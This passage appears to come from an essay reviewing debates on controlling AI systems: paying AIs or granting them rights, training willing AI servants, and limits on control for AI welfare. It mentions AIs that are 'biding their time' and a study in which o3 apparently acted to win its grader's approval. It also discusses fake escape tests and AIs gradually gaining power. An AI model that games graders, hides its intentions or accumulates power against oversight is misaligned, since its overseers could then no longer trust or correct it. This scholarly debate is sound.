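Offers of pay, bargains or rights work only if AIs believe them. Sparta reportedly killed the helots who came forward to be freed, which would have taught the others never to accept such an offer. Finlinson therefore thinks developers may test AIs with fake chances to escape but should never make fake offers of cooperation. She suggests public promises, legal structures, and a foundation that would later pay AIs that had cooperated.

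Barnett doubts that paying an AI means much without legal rights, because a company could switch the AI off and never let it spend the money. Shlegeris agrees that legal enforcement would help but sees the difference as one of degree, since a government could also cancel an AI's rights later. Breaking a promise may be worse than never making one, as unrest rose among Russia's former serfs when the reform gave them less than they expected.

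### AIs that want no pay

A company might avoid these problems by training an AI to want to do the work for its own sake. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, calls an AI servant willing if it desires to serve and has no contrary desires. A servant who works for wages or from fear of punishment is not willing in this sense. The company would not need to pay a willing servant to make it work, or to guard against its rebellion.

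Incentives would matter only where such training had failed, and the company might not know where that was. A willing AI and one that was biding its time could both decline payment. Money also might not appeal to a misaligned AI. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied behaved as if it cared about its grader's approval, so payment might have no effect on it.

### Who would own the wealth?

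AIs can work without rest and may soon outnumber people, so they could come to own most of the world's wealth. Salib and Goldstein would tax large fortunes, whether people or AIs held them, and redistribute the money. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* compares people to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance as a class but often stayed rich by investing in industry. But those aristocrats started with land and political influence. People who live on wages would have nothing similar to invest, and would depend on a government still able to tax AIs.

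Rights may also be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein expect that weak AIs would remain controllable after receiving rights, and that people would unite to cancel those rights if AIs did something frightening. Their expectation is less reassuring if AIs gain power gradually and no single event alarms everyone. Customers, employees and investors who relied on AI-owned businesses would have reasons to defend them.

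This reply also conflicts with the rest of their argument. AIs have little reason to trust rights that people can easily cancel, but if the rights are hard to cancel, people could not easily undo a mistake in granting them. A company could begin with something easier to reverse, such as a small account for an AI to spend on computing time, but then the AI would also have less to lose by misbehaving.

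### AI welfare as a limit on control

Some people would limit control for the AIs' own sake. Finlinson argues that AIs could matter morally if they became conscious, or perhaps if they had complex goals and could reflect on them. Control would then be bad for them in some ways because it frustrates those goals. She still thinks control can be justified as self-defense, and because most digital minds will exist in the future and would benefit from a peaceful transition. Even if today's AIs matter morally, she estimates that together they count for no more than 100,000 to a few million people.

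Schwitzgebel (2023) takes a stricter view in *We Shouldn't "Box" Superintelligent AIs*, arguing that if an AI is a moral person, confining it to a fake world to see how it behaves amounts to imprisoning and deceiving someone who has done nothing wrong. He would allow confinement when the risk is very large, as in a quarantine, but only by government agencies supervised by courts that take the AI's possible rights seriously. He accepts that these limits would increase the danger to people, and says we should not build such AIs if we are unwilling to bear it.

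Following his rules would make control more expensive, because companies could no longer freely run many of the tests that make AIs cheaper to check than people. Salib and Goldstein prefer not to base rights on consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure, and argue that AIs could look after their own welfare if they were free to make contracts. If AIs have welfare, a company's accounts leave out any harm that control does to them, much as slaveholders' accounts left out the harm slavery did to the enslaved.
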